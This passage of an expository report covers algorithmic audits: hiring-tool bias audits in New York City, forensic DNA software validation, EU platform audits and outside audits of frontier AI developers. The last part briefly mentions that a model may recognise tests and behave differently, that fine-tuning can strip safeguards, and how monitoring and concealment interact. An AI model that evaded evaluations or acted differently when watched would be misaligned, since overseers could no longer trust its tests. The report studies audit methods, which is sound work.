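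The last two refusals matter most. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the department has this power but rarely uses it.

Enforcement may be getting tougher. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has run the department since early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, though it focuses more on pricing and subscriptions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, a report on a City Council hearing in October 2026, describes Levine's strategy as enforcing existing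 laws.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a fine under Local Law 144, though the city may have issued one that wasn't reported. The Comptroller described enforcement actions as rare, which implies there were some, but they could have been warnings or other steps short of a fine.

### The case for the law

Supporters can fairly reply that most of these criticisms are possible only because the law exists. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law "first-in-the-nation". Before it took effect, a few vendors had published studies of their own tools, but the public had no collection of selection rates from commercial hiring software. An open dataset now contains 116 audits. Researchers found the random test scores and the impossible ratios by reading documents that employers otherwise had no reason to post.

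More than half of the audits also revealed a disparity that would justify further questions under the four-fifths rule. Federal officials would normally have needed a complaint before they saw such figures. The law also gave auditors work and a chance to try out methods on real systems.

The law may even have had unseen benefits. A vendor that expected to publish its ratios might have fixed its tool first, or an employer might have dropped a tool after a bad draft report. Neither change would appear in the published audits, and nobody collected comparable data before the law. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

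The audits sometimes reveal bias, but not reliably. A low impact ratio based on real applicants is a good reason to investigate. A summary with no low ratios is weak evidence of fairness, especially when it pools several employers' data or leaves out many applicants.

### Testing a stricter law

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws. They want employers to register a compliant audit before using a tool, and the regulator to keep every audit in a public archive, in a standard format. Auditors would get more access, test for more kinds of discrimination, measure disparities at the cut-offs employers actually use, and calculate bounds for missing data. Employers would also have to disclose who reviewed the results and how they acted on them.

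Practising auditors have also made proposals. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) derives a fuller set of criteria for New York audits from its authors' experience of bias testing and from the law, and argues that mathematical measures alone can't capture the effects of bias. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of the auditing firm Eticas.ai, describes software that automates the required calculations. It identifies data reliability, the groups covered and the choice of metrics as areas where other cities could improve on the law. Both teams sell audits, but researchers who don't sell them have raised largely the same concerns.

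These changes would probably produce better documents. The city could run three studies to find out whether they would also make hiring fairer.

The department could start by choosing 100 employers at random from those that have published no audit, asking what tools they use and checking the answers against their records. If 40 were using covered tools, the true share among such employers would probably be between 30% and 50%. If only two were, the small number of published audits would be much less worrying. The department wouldn't need a stricter law to do this if the Comptroller is right about its powers.

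Next, the city could check whether published results are correct. Independent analysts would take a random sample of audits, obtain the underlying records and recalculate the ratios for each job at the actual cut-off. Large differences from the published results would show that auditors need tighter rules on data and methods.

The hardest study would measure how stricter rules affect applicants. The city could introduce the rules in stages and choose by lottery which employers go first. Researchers would then send employers in both groups matched applications that differ only in the name, and compare the responses. Employers couldn't adjust their responses to the test applications because they wouldn't know which ones were tests. Better published ratios would not be enough, since an employer can improve a ratio by pooling its data differently.

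Suppose employers under the old rules respond to 10% of applications with white-sounding names and 7% of those with Black-sounding names, and stricter rules close the gap by raising the 7% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this change, researchers would need about 2,900 applications for each type of name under each set of rules, or roughly 11,700 in total. They would need more if each employer received many applications, because responses from the same employer tend to be similar. Samples of this size are feasible. A study of discrimination by large US companies, which Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed, used about 83,000 applications to 108 firms.

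Fictitious applicants can't easily play a vendor's assessment games, so for tools like pymetrics's, the researchers would have to compare real selection records from before and after the change. If the stricter rules produced many more audits but left the gap between matched applicants unchanged, the city would have a good reason to stop relying on disclosure and consider a pass mark.

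## Whether an audit can meet its standard and miss its purpose

An audit that uses random test scores may satisfy New York City's law, but it can't reveal any bias. Other audit standards can have the same weakness. Supporters of standards say that an agreed set of requirements improves the worst audits and makes results comparable, so a buyer or a judge doesn't have to examine every audit from scratch. Critics reply that a vague standard makes a weak audit more persuasive without making it any better. They call it audit washing when someone uses a weak audit to lend credibility to an inadequate system.

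Either side could be right about a particular standard, depending on which audits it rules out. Jin and colleagues' study of forensic DNA software provides the most detailed evidence.

### Software that interprets DNA mixtures

A swab from a crime scene often contains DNA from several people. Crime labs use probabilistic genotyping software to work out how strongly such a mixture points to a suspect. An analyst enters the DNA data, the suspect's profile and an estimate of how many people contributed to the mixture. The software then calculates a likelihood ratio:

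**P(DNA data | suspect contributed) / P(DNA data | unknown person contributed instead)**

A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed as if the suspect did not. It doesn't mean that the suspect is 1,000 times as likely to have contributed as not, because that also depends on the other evidence. The developers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say that 91 US labs use it and that it has been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

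Before a lab uses such a program in real cases, it has to test the program on mixtures whose contributors it knows. Labs call this internal validation, and Jin and colleagues treat it as an audit. Its main purpose is to find the program's limits. A lab might learn, for example, that it can rely on the results for three-person mixtures but not for five-person ones. In 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, which sets requirements for these tests.

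### Five reports that could pass

Jin and colleagues found five validation reports in a voluntary public repository. All were on STRmix, two from New York City's lab and one each from labs in Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County, Florida. They listed every action that ASB 018 introduces with "shall" and looked in each report for a passage that could satisfy it. Where the wording was unclear, they chose the most lenient reading. They then worked out the standard's goals from its text and an accompanying factsheet, and compared the reports with those goals.

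All five reports could pass as compliant, yet they fell short of the goals at each of the five audit stages.

| Stage | What the standard aims for | What the reports show |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Test the software together with the analyst, on samples like those in real cases | Two labs entered the true number of contributors; only two set out to test mixtures of relatives |
| Choice of standards | Decide beforehand what performance is acceptable | Expectations such as "high", often with no figure |
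| Performance analysis | Measure errors on many types of sample, with enough of each | Accuracy tests on one-person samples only; one lab tested precision on a single mixture |
| Judgement | Identify unacceptable results and restrict use accordingly | No lab ruled out any type of sample because of the failures it saw |
| Communication | Let outsiders check and repeat the work | Vague descriptions of samples; missing results for people who hadn't contributed |

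The shortfall in scope may be the most serious. In real cases nobody knows the true number of contributors, and analysts often misjudge it. In New York's 2021 tests, they underestimated it for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software then missed some of the real contributors. A lab that enters the true number in its tests never sees these errors. New York's report said that trained analysts would notice and correct some of the software's mistakes, but the lab hadn't tested whether they could.

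In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly implicated up to 1.3% of the people who hadn't contributed to a mixture and missed up to 16% of those who had. The lab concluded that the software had performed "as expected". A prosecutor and a defence lawyer might disagree about whether these error rates are acceptable, and the report doesn't specify what rate would have been too high.

Sample sizes also varied. Maryland used 17 five-person mixtures to test for these errors, while New York's 2021 study used 40. If a lab found no errors in 17 randomly chosen mixtures, it could be 95% confident only that the software fails on no more than about one such mixture in six. With 40, the limit would be about one in 14. None of the reports discusses whether its samples were large enough.

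These results are better evidence of what ASB 018 permits than of what effect it has had. Only Maryland's report claims to comply with it. Three of the others predate it, and New York's 2021 report doesn't mention it. A stricter assessor might have failed some of the five. STRmix's developers appear to have done some of the testing and supplied a report template, so the template may partly explain the similarities between reports. The study doesn't establish how often STRmix is wrong in real cases.

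### How the wording allows a thin audit

Some of ASB 018's requirements are worded so that labs can meet them with very little work. Labs must "address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision, and must "consider the effect of overestimating and underestimating the number of contributors". A lab can meet the second requirement by changing the number and noting whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls, without counting how often the software then points to the wrong person. Palm Beach's lab addressed precision for a new version of STRmix partly by citing its tests of an older version.

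ASB 018 leaves important terms undefined. It calls for "sufficient studies" but gives no way to decide what is sufficient, so Jin and colleagues accepted any set of at least two samples that varied in some relevant way. It also describes validation as a way to determine the software's "limitations". The factsheet explains that these are boundaries on the kinds of DNA profile for which a lab can use the program effectively, but labs have to comply only with the standard, not the factsheet.

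The standard also sets separate requirements for error rates and the analyst's inputs, even though the two need to be tested together. Neither requires a lab to measure how the inputs affect the errors. A lab can therefore satisfy both by testing the software's error rates with the correct number of contributors, then changing that number in a separate experiment. It can also test degraded DNA separately. New York's lab artificially degraded one person's sample and checked whether the software still identified that person, but not whether it would wrongly implicate someone else.

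Finally, ASB 018 leaves out steps that its other requirements depend on. Test samples must represent the range that the lab intends to analyse, but the lab doesn't have to write that range down, and none of the five labs did. Without a written range, an outsider can't check whether the samples represent it.

### Why compliance matters in court

Before a US jury hears DNA evidence, a judge may hold a hearing on whether the method is reliable enough. In federal courts, one factor is whether standards control its use. In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), the court found that a genotyping program complied with the relevant standards, including those of the standards board, and counted this in favour of admitting the evidence.

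Judges have also excluded results when the samples fell outside the range that the lab had validated. Jin and colleagues cite two such cases, *United States v. Ortiz* and *United States v. Johnston*. A defence lawyer can't argue this if the lab never set a range. A lab with a less informative audit could therefore find it easier to get its evidence admitted, provided the judge accepts compliance as a sign of quality.

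Some labs limit what they report, for example by treating likelihood ratios between 0.001 and 1,000 as inconclusive. Doing so protects suspects from weak false matches but not from strong ones, which can occur when a suspect shares much of a real contributor's DNA profile.

### Audits of systems with several parts

ASB 018 defines the system under test as "software, or software and hardware", which leaves out the analyst. Auditors elsewhere make the same mistake even without such a standard. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* reviews audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work with each other and with the people and institutions around them. Suppose a hospital uses one model to summarise patients' records and another to predict risk from the summaries. Each model could pass its own tests even if the summaries omit a fact that the second model needs.

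The review screened 4,259 documents and found only 58 that treated such connections as central. Many of those still reported a model's performance as that of the whole system. One was presented as an audit of systems for classifying melanoma but reported only measures of the model, such as sensitivity. So vague standards can't be the only reason audits are narrow. Auditors probably also test the model because it is the easiest part to test.

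Supporters of standards can cite the same review. The 58 documents used more than 28 approaches to assess 33 different qualities, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Two auditors could therefore examine the same AI system in a hospital and produce reports with almost nothing in common. But nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method instead of applying one, so the figures describe the research literature better than they describe what working auditors do.

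### What audits of large platforms concluded

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a larger test case. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission an independent audit every year. The audits cover many subjects, including recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see. For each legal duty, the auditor gives an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative.

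KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds:

| Opinion on individual duties | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look much worse, with 19 of 23 services rated negative in 2025, but a service can receive a negative overall opinion for failing only a few of its many duties.

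KPMG interprets the higher share of positive opinions as steady improvement. It may be partly right, but it sells these audits, and other things changed between the rounds. Four platforms were new in 2025. X had replaced FTI Consulting, which criticized it in the first audit report, with BDO, and received no negative opinions on individual duties in the second round. The shares also seem to exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, since the three categories add up to 100%.

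Those omissions can be large. In the first round, the accounting firm EY reached no conclusion on Facebook's compliance with 14 provisions, because the European Commission was investigating them and might have had evidence that EY hadn't seen. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) finds nothing in Article 37 that allows this. FTI, which audited X, did give opinions on duties under investigation, and some of those opinions were negative. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that an industry group whose members include EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases. An audit can therefore follow professional guidance and still leave out the duties that most need checking.

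### Benchmarks from the auditee

Under the DSA, users must be able to choose between a platform's recommender options through a setting that is "directly and easily accessible". The law doesn't define the phrase. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* collected the definitions that platforms gave their first auditors:

| Platform | Its benchmark for "directly and easily accessible" |
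|---|---|
| Facebook | Intuitive, reliable and easy-to-find entry points |
| Pinterest | A pop-up at first, then a short path through the settings |
| Snapchat | Visible, and available to all users |
| TikTok | Partly redacted |
| YouTube and X | None stated |

The EU's rules on these audits require platforms to hand over their own benchmarks. Holznagel argues that auditors should treat these as information and interpret the law themselves. In the Facebook audit, EY instead used the text of the law as its criteria and added Meta's definitions where they existed. EY's contract ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no instance of EY calling one of Meta's definitions inadequate. In effect, Meta helped decide what it had to do to pass. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets organisations choose many of their own criteria.

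The tests also varied. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. For YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after a user changed the settings. For Facebook and Instagram, EY reported checking that the options existed and were easy to reach. KPMG wrote that it lacked the evidence to tell whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the audit period.

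Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while other platforms passed with less evidence. This would penalise candour if the pattern were general, but four reports by two firms are too few to establish that, and the confidential versions may contain more detail about the tests. Similar problems appear elsewhere, however. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* reports that auditors interpreted the duty on disclosure of influencer marketing inconsistently, yet passed all eight platforms it examined. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) also finds significant problems in how the auditors of nineteen services verified transparency.

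### Meta's feed setting

Large platforms must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. In its audit of the period to June 2024, EY found Facebook's options directly and easily accessible. The audit didn't mention a problem that Holznagel pointed out a year later. The choice didn't last, so users who had turned profiling off could find it on again.

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that in October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court found that the setting was not directly and easily accessible in several places, including Facebook's homepage. Bits of Freedom (2025) quotes the judge as saying that a choice that doesn't persist "runs counter to the purpose of the DSA". Meta changed the design for Dutch users in January 2026, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026), and lost its appeal in March.

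The ruling doesn't prove that EY was wrong, because it came more than a year after the audit period and Meta could have changed its apps in between. But Meta's benchmark was whether users could find the setting, so an auditor could apply it correctly without checking whether a user's choice lasted. Anyone with a phone could have checked that in minutes by changing the setting and restarting the app.

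Auditors do criticise platforms on some duties. In the second round, 43% of opinions were negative on the duty to tell people promptly what happened to content they had reported and how to challenge the decision. No opinion on recommender systems was negative. Platforms may comply better with the recommender rules, but compliance with those rules may also be harder to judge. An auditor can check a notice for a date and a complaints link, while the term "easily accessible" in the recommender rules leaves much more room for argument.

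### The case for flexible wording

Standards can also be too specific. Suppose ASB 018 required labs to test every combination of one to five contributors, three amounts of DNA, and related or unrelated people. That would make 27 types of sample, three with one contributor and six for each larger number, since relatedness only applies when there are at least two contributors. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% for each type, a lab would need at least 59 error-free samples of each, or 1,593 in total. A small lab that never analyses five-person mixtures would waste the effort of testing them, and the list might be out of date when the next version of the software arrived.

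Solarova and colleagues likewise warn that rigid rules might not suit different platforms or keep up with changing algorithms. Holznagel even welcomes some disagreement between auditors, because competing interpretations can help settle what a new law requires.

These are good reasons to let auditors use judgement, but not to let them hide it. When FTI assessed whether X's terms and conditions were clear, it chose readability tests and named its benchmark, so another expert could object to that choice. Jin and colleagues make a similar distinction. A standard doesn't have to set an acceptable error rate for every lab, but it can require each lab to set its own in advance and report whether the software met it.

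### Tighter drafting

Jin and colleagues recommend that standards name who must do each task, state the minimum work and include the intermediate steps. Drafters should ask how little an audit could do and still comply. They should also consult people who don't use the standard, such as defence lawyers, since labs have an interest in keeping the requirements flexible.

ASB 018's rule on the number of contributors might then become:

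- Before testing, the lab shall list the types of sample it intends to analyse and the highest error rates it will accept for each.
- The lab's own analysts shall estimate the number of contributors without knowing the true number.
- The lab shall report false positives and false negatives for each type, using those estimates.
- The lab shall not use the software on any type that exceeds its limits.

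The lab still chooses the samples and limits in this version, but an outsider could tell whether it had complied. A lab could set limits that are far too generous, but it would then have to defend them in court.

For platforms, Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests with simulated users. To find out whether a platform profiles minors to target ads at them, auditors would create accounts for teenagers and young adults with the same interests. They would run each account for up to an hour a day over, for example, 20 days and count the ads that matched those interests. The idea is sound, but the proposed decision rule is flawed because auditors would conclude that profiling is happening unless minors see significantly fewer personalised ads than adults. With too few accounts, they could easily miss a real difference and wrongly find against the platform. Auditors would do better to compare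 minors with different interests and check whether the ads match those interests, while allowing for ads that merely match the video on screen.

### Planting known faults

Nobody has yet shown that tighter wording makes auditors find more faults. Researchers could test this by giving crime labs a modified copy of a genotyping program with known faults. It might wrongly implicate contributors' siblings, or miss contributors when the analyst underestimates how many there are. Half the labs, chosen at random, would follow ASB 018 as it stands, and the rest would follow a tighter version. Assessors who didn't know about the faults would decide which audits complied. The researchers would count in how many compliant audits the lab found each fault and restricted the program's use because of it.

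If 30% of labs found a particular fault under the current wording and 70% under the new one, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require this many labs in each group:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3)² ≈ 21**

The study would need about 42 labs, nearly half of those that use STRmix in the United States, so recruitment would be hard. Labs might also work more carefully than usual if they knew about the study. But the results would still be informative. If most compliant audits found the faults under the current wording, critics would have less reason to worry about that wording. If few found them under either wording, the labs' skills, resources or incentives would probably matter more than the wording.

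The European Commission could run a smaller version by having a platform give its auditors a test app in which the feed setting resets after a restart. A cheaper option would be to compare audit opinions with later rulings on the same duty and period. But auditors often withhold opinions on duties under investigation, so the cases most likely to end in a ruling would often have no opinion to compare.

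## How much access and independence auditors need

A tighter standard helps only if auditors can see the evidence it requires and can report their findings without losing their access or their fees. The companies that develop the most capable AI models largely control that access and those fees. In a 2024 review, Casper and colleagues reported that most publicly known voluntary external audits were black-box, meaning that auditors submitted inputs and studied the outputs. They argued that this is not enough access for a rigorous audit.

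### What black-box testing misses

Auditors who see only outputs cannot search for failures efficiently. The image in the earlier robustness example had 150,528 numbers. An auditor could learn which way to nudge each number to bring the model closer to an error by changing them one at a time and checking the model's score, but this would take 150,529 queries, including one for the original image. An auditor with access to the model's internals can find the direction for every number with a single calculation. Black-box attackers have better methods than changing one number at a time, but Casper and colleagues regard many of them as inefficient versions of white-box methods.

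The advantage of white-box access is smaller for text, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, and people writing prompts by hand have found some of the most effective attacks on language models. Outsiders can also use white-box methods indirectly. Several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed them on openly available models and then tried them on the closed ones.

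Deeper access matters more when an auditor wants evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose the auditor is checking whether a model panders to users' political views. A thousand conversations with no pandering don't rule it out in the next one. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. But a better classifier might succeed, and research on reading models' internals is immature.

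Auditors can also retrain a model to find harmful abilities that its safety training suppressed but did not remove. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safeguards. Such testing matters most if customers can retrain the model themselves or if someone might steal it.

Auditors can use documents and data to learn why a fault exists. With the insurer's CV tool, for example, they might find that the penalty for career breaks came from the vendor's "good hire" labels. The vendor's test results would also let them concentrate on what the vendor hasn't tested. For an ordinary product like this one, such records are probably more useful to auditors than the model's weights.

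A company that knows an auditor's test cases in advance can also adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box testing as the necessary minimum. Black-box testing works the same way on every kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and gives direct evidence of what a system does. The paper says the results are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour. That claim is too strong, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. The paper doesn't settle when auditors need deeper access, so it doesn't conflict much with Casper and colleagues.

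How much access an auditor needs probably depends on the claim being audited. An auditor can establish that a tool selected women at 0.73 times the rate of men using only the tool's decisions and the applicants' sex, but needs far more access to establish that a model can't do something dangerous.

METR (2026) couldn't set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities from its pre-release tests. It submitted 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic. More internal evidence would have helped, but so would harder tasks, which METR could have written without anyone's permission.

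### Protecting secrets

Developers object that auditors could leak trade secrets or the model itself. The concern is reasonable, especially for the model's weights, since a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. Google made a weaker argument in 2021, when it told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

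They describe three kinds of protection, which a company could combine:

- Technical. The weights stay on the company's servers, and auditors send in programs that run on them. Alternatively, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, and then submit the tests to run on the real ones.
- Physical. Auditors work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
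- Legal. Auditors sign non-disclosure agreements and face penalties for breaking them, as financial auditors do.

The technical option does not fully protect the weights, because a determined auditor could reconstruct them from some results that seem harmless. Casper and colleagues also argue that employees who move to a competitor may leak more know-how than auditors would. Their argument is good for know-how but weaker for weights, because every extra person with access gives thieves another account to attack.

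Auditors need protection too, because a company that hosts their tests may be able to watch them. In one trial, Anthropic and AISI used secure hardware to hide each side's material from the other, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial and proposes that every audit of a leading developer state how much its readers must take on trust. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

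| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal information | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of internals, safety documents, staff interviews | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs |
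| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers no more than about a year behind the leading edge, and AAL-2 soon for those at the leading edge. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. AAL-3 might follow in 2027 with enough investment, and they call AAL-4 infeasible today. Their very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two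 levels.

The higher levels cover the whole company because an audit of one model can be correct and still mislead. The auditor may examine the public chatbot while employees use a less restricted version with wider permissions. The company may change a filter the week after the test. The public product may be secure while the model's weights are stored on a poorly protected server.

The scheme would make audits easier to compare, and the paper is unusually frank in listing what each level can't detect. But the levels describe effort and access, and nobody has measured how many more faults an AAL-2 audit finds than an AAL-1 audit. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to gain from demand for deeper audits.

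### Mistakes and deliberate deception

Financial auditing shows that outsiders can routinely examine confidential records, but it has been much less successful at catching deliberate fraud. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of failures that can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They add that conflicts of interest remained after the US reforms that followed Enron, and that the public still expects an audit to rule out fraud, which auditors don't promise.

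Ordinary audit methods assume that the company isn't hiding anything. Suppose a developer has 40 models and leaves the most dangerous one off the list it gives the auditor. The auditor could test the other 39, with full access to their weights, and find nothing wrong. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 have this weakness, so their reports should state that the auditor relied on the company's list.

At AAL-3, auditors check the list against something that is harder to fake, such as the use of computing power. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then need:

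**10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days**

If the auditors account for 95% of the chips' time over a year, about 1.8 million chip-days remain unexplained, too few for a secret run of that size. At 90%, about 3.65 million remain, which is enough. The method won't catch a smaller run that retrains an existing model, and it fails if the company has chips the auditors don't know about.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

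OpenAI has supported outside testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but developers have recently begun to give some outsiders much deeper access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company gave the team equipment and workspace. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

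| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's earlier review of an Anthropic risk report | The company's internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Employee-like access | Anthropic can't veto but can require some redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

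In the earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report that Anthropic made no redactions and that its feedback didn't change their conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, treats the end of Anthropic's veto as the main news about the new arrangement. Ending the veto is an improvement even if Anthropic never used it, because readers no longer have to wonder which reviews they haven't seen.

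METR's first results under high access came in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold, a finding that an evaluator controlled by the company would probably have left out.

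Redaction remains a serious limit. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but have to trust METR's judgement of it. A second opinion would have been most useful on this evidence, because METR noted that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

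*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, close social ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced the terms, so it couldn't consider METR's right to publish. Its point about authority still holds, because a company can end a voluntary arrangement. Bank supervisors, whom Anthropic's chief executive cited as a precedent, don't need a bank's consent to examine it again. Using several evaluators, as OpenAI does, makes it harder to silence them all, but because METR works with both companies, evaluations at both could miss the same problems.

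### Annual audits in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which makes audits mandatory for large developers. The requirement covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

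The auditor checks whether the company has published a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follows it, and makes the required disclosures. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough power.

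The Act limits this audit to compliance with one of its sections, so it doesn't cover the rules on reporting safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law firm's briefing (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), describes the audit more broadly, as one of compliance with the Act's obligations.

The Act defines independence mainly in financial terms. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The developer also chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the following year. The Act sets no waiting period for auditors who recently worked for the developer, though the report must disclose conflicts of interest. By Costanza-Chock and colleagues' definition this is a second-party audit, although the Act's term is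 "third party".

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require auditors to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The access clause doesn't mention model weights, but the framework must cover how the developer secures unreleased weights, so auditors and developers may disagree about whether a compliance audit needs access to them.

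Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, and generally has to describe and justify them. State officials can request the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. They may obtain an unredacted copy by other means, since another clause mentions unredacted copies in officials' possession.

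The audit could also share a weakness of the EU's platform audits, because each developer writes the thresholds in its own framework. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The first penalty may be no more than the cost of a thorough audit.

### Other states, the White House and Congress

California and New York have similar laws on leading developers but don't require an audit. The laws only require developers to describe their use of third parties, according to a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so.

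Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in autumn 2026. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the accord to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Under that wording, a few weeks of black-box testing might be enough to keep the pledge.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

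- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

The last of these would deal most directly with SE Gyges's complaint, since a company couldn't send the evaluators away. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits could continue. The Illinois Act also lets officials accept compliance with federal rules instead, if those rules require independent audits that are at least as strict.

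### Who should pay

The argument for making the audited company pay is that it creates the risk and has the money, and that no public fund has to exist first. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it from inside, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

An auditor who depends on a client for income has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an audit firm earns $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If a critical report makes losing the contract 30 percentage points more likely, it costs the firm an expected $1.5 million. If a lenient report carries a 5% risk of a scandal that would cost the firm $10 million, its expected cost is only $0.5 million. The firm may still write the critical report out of professional pride, but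 it has a financial incentive not to. Illinois's ban on results-based fees doesn't remove this incentive, because it comes from the firm's hope of keeping the client.

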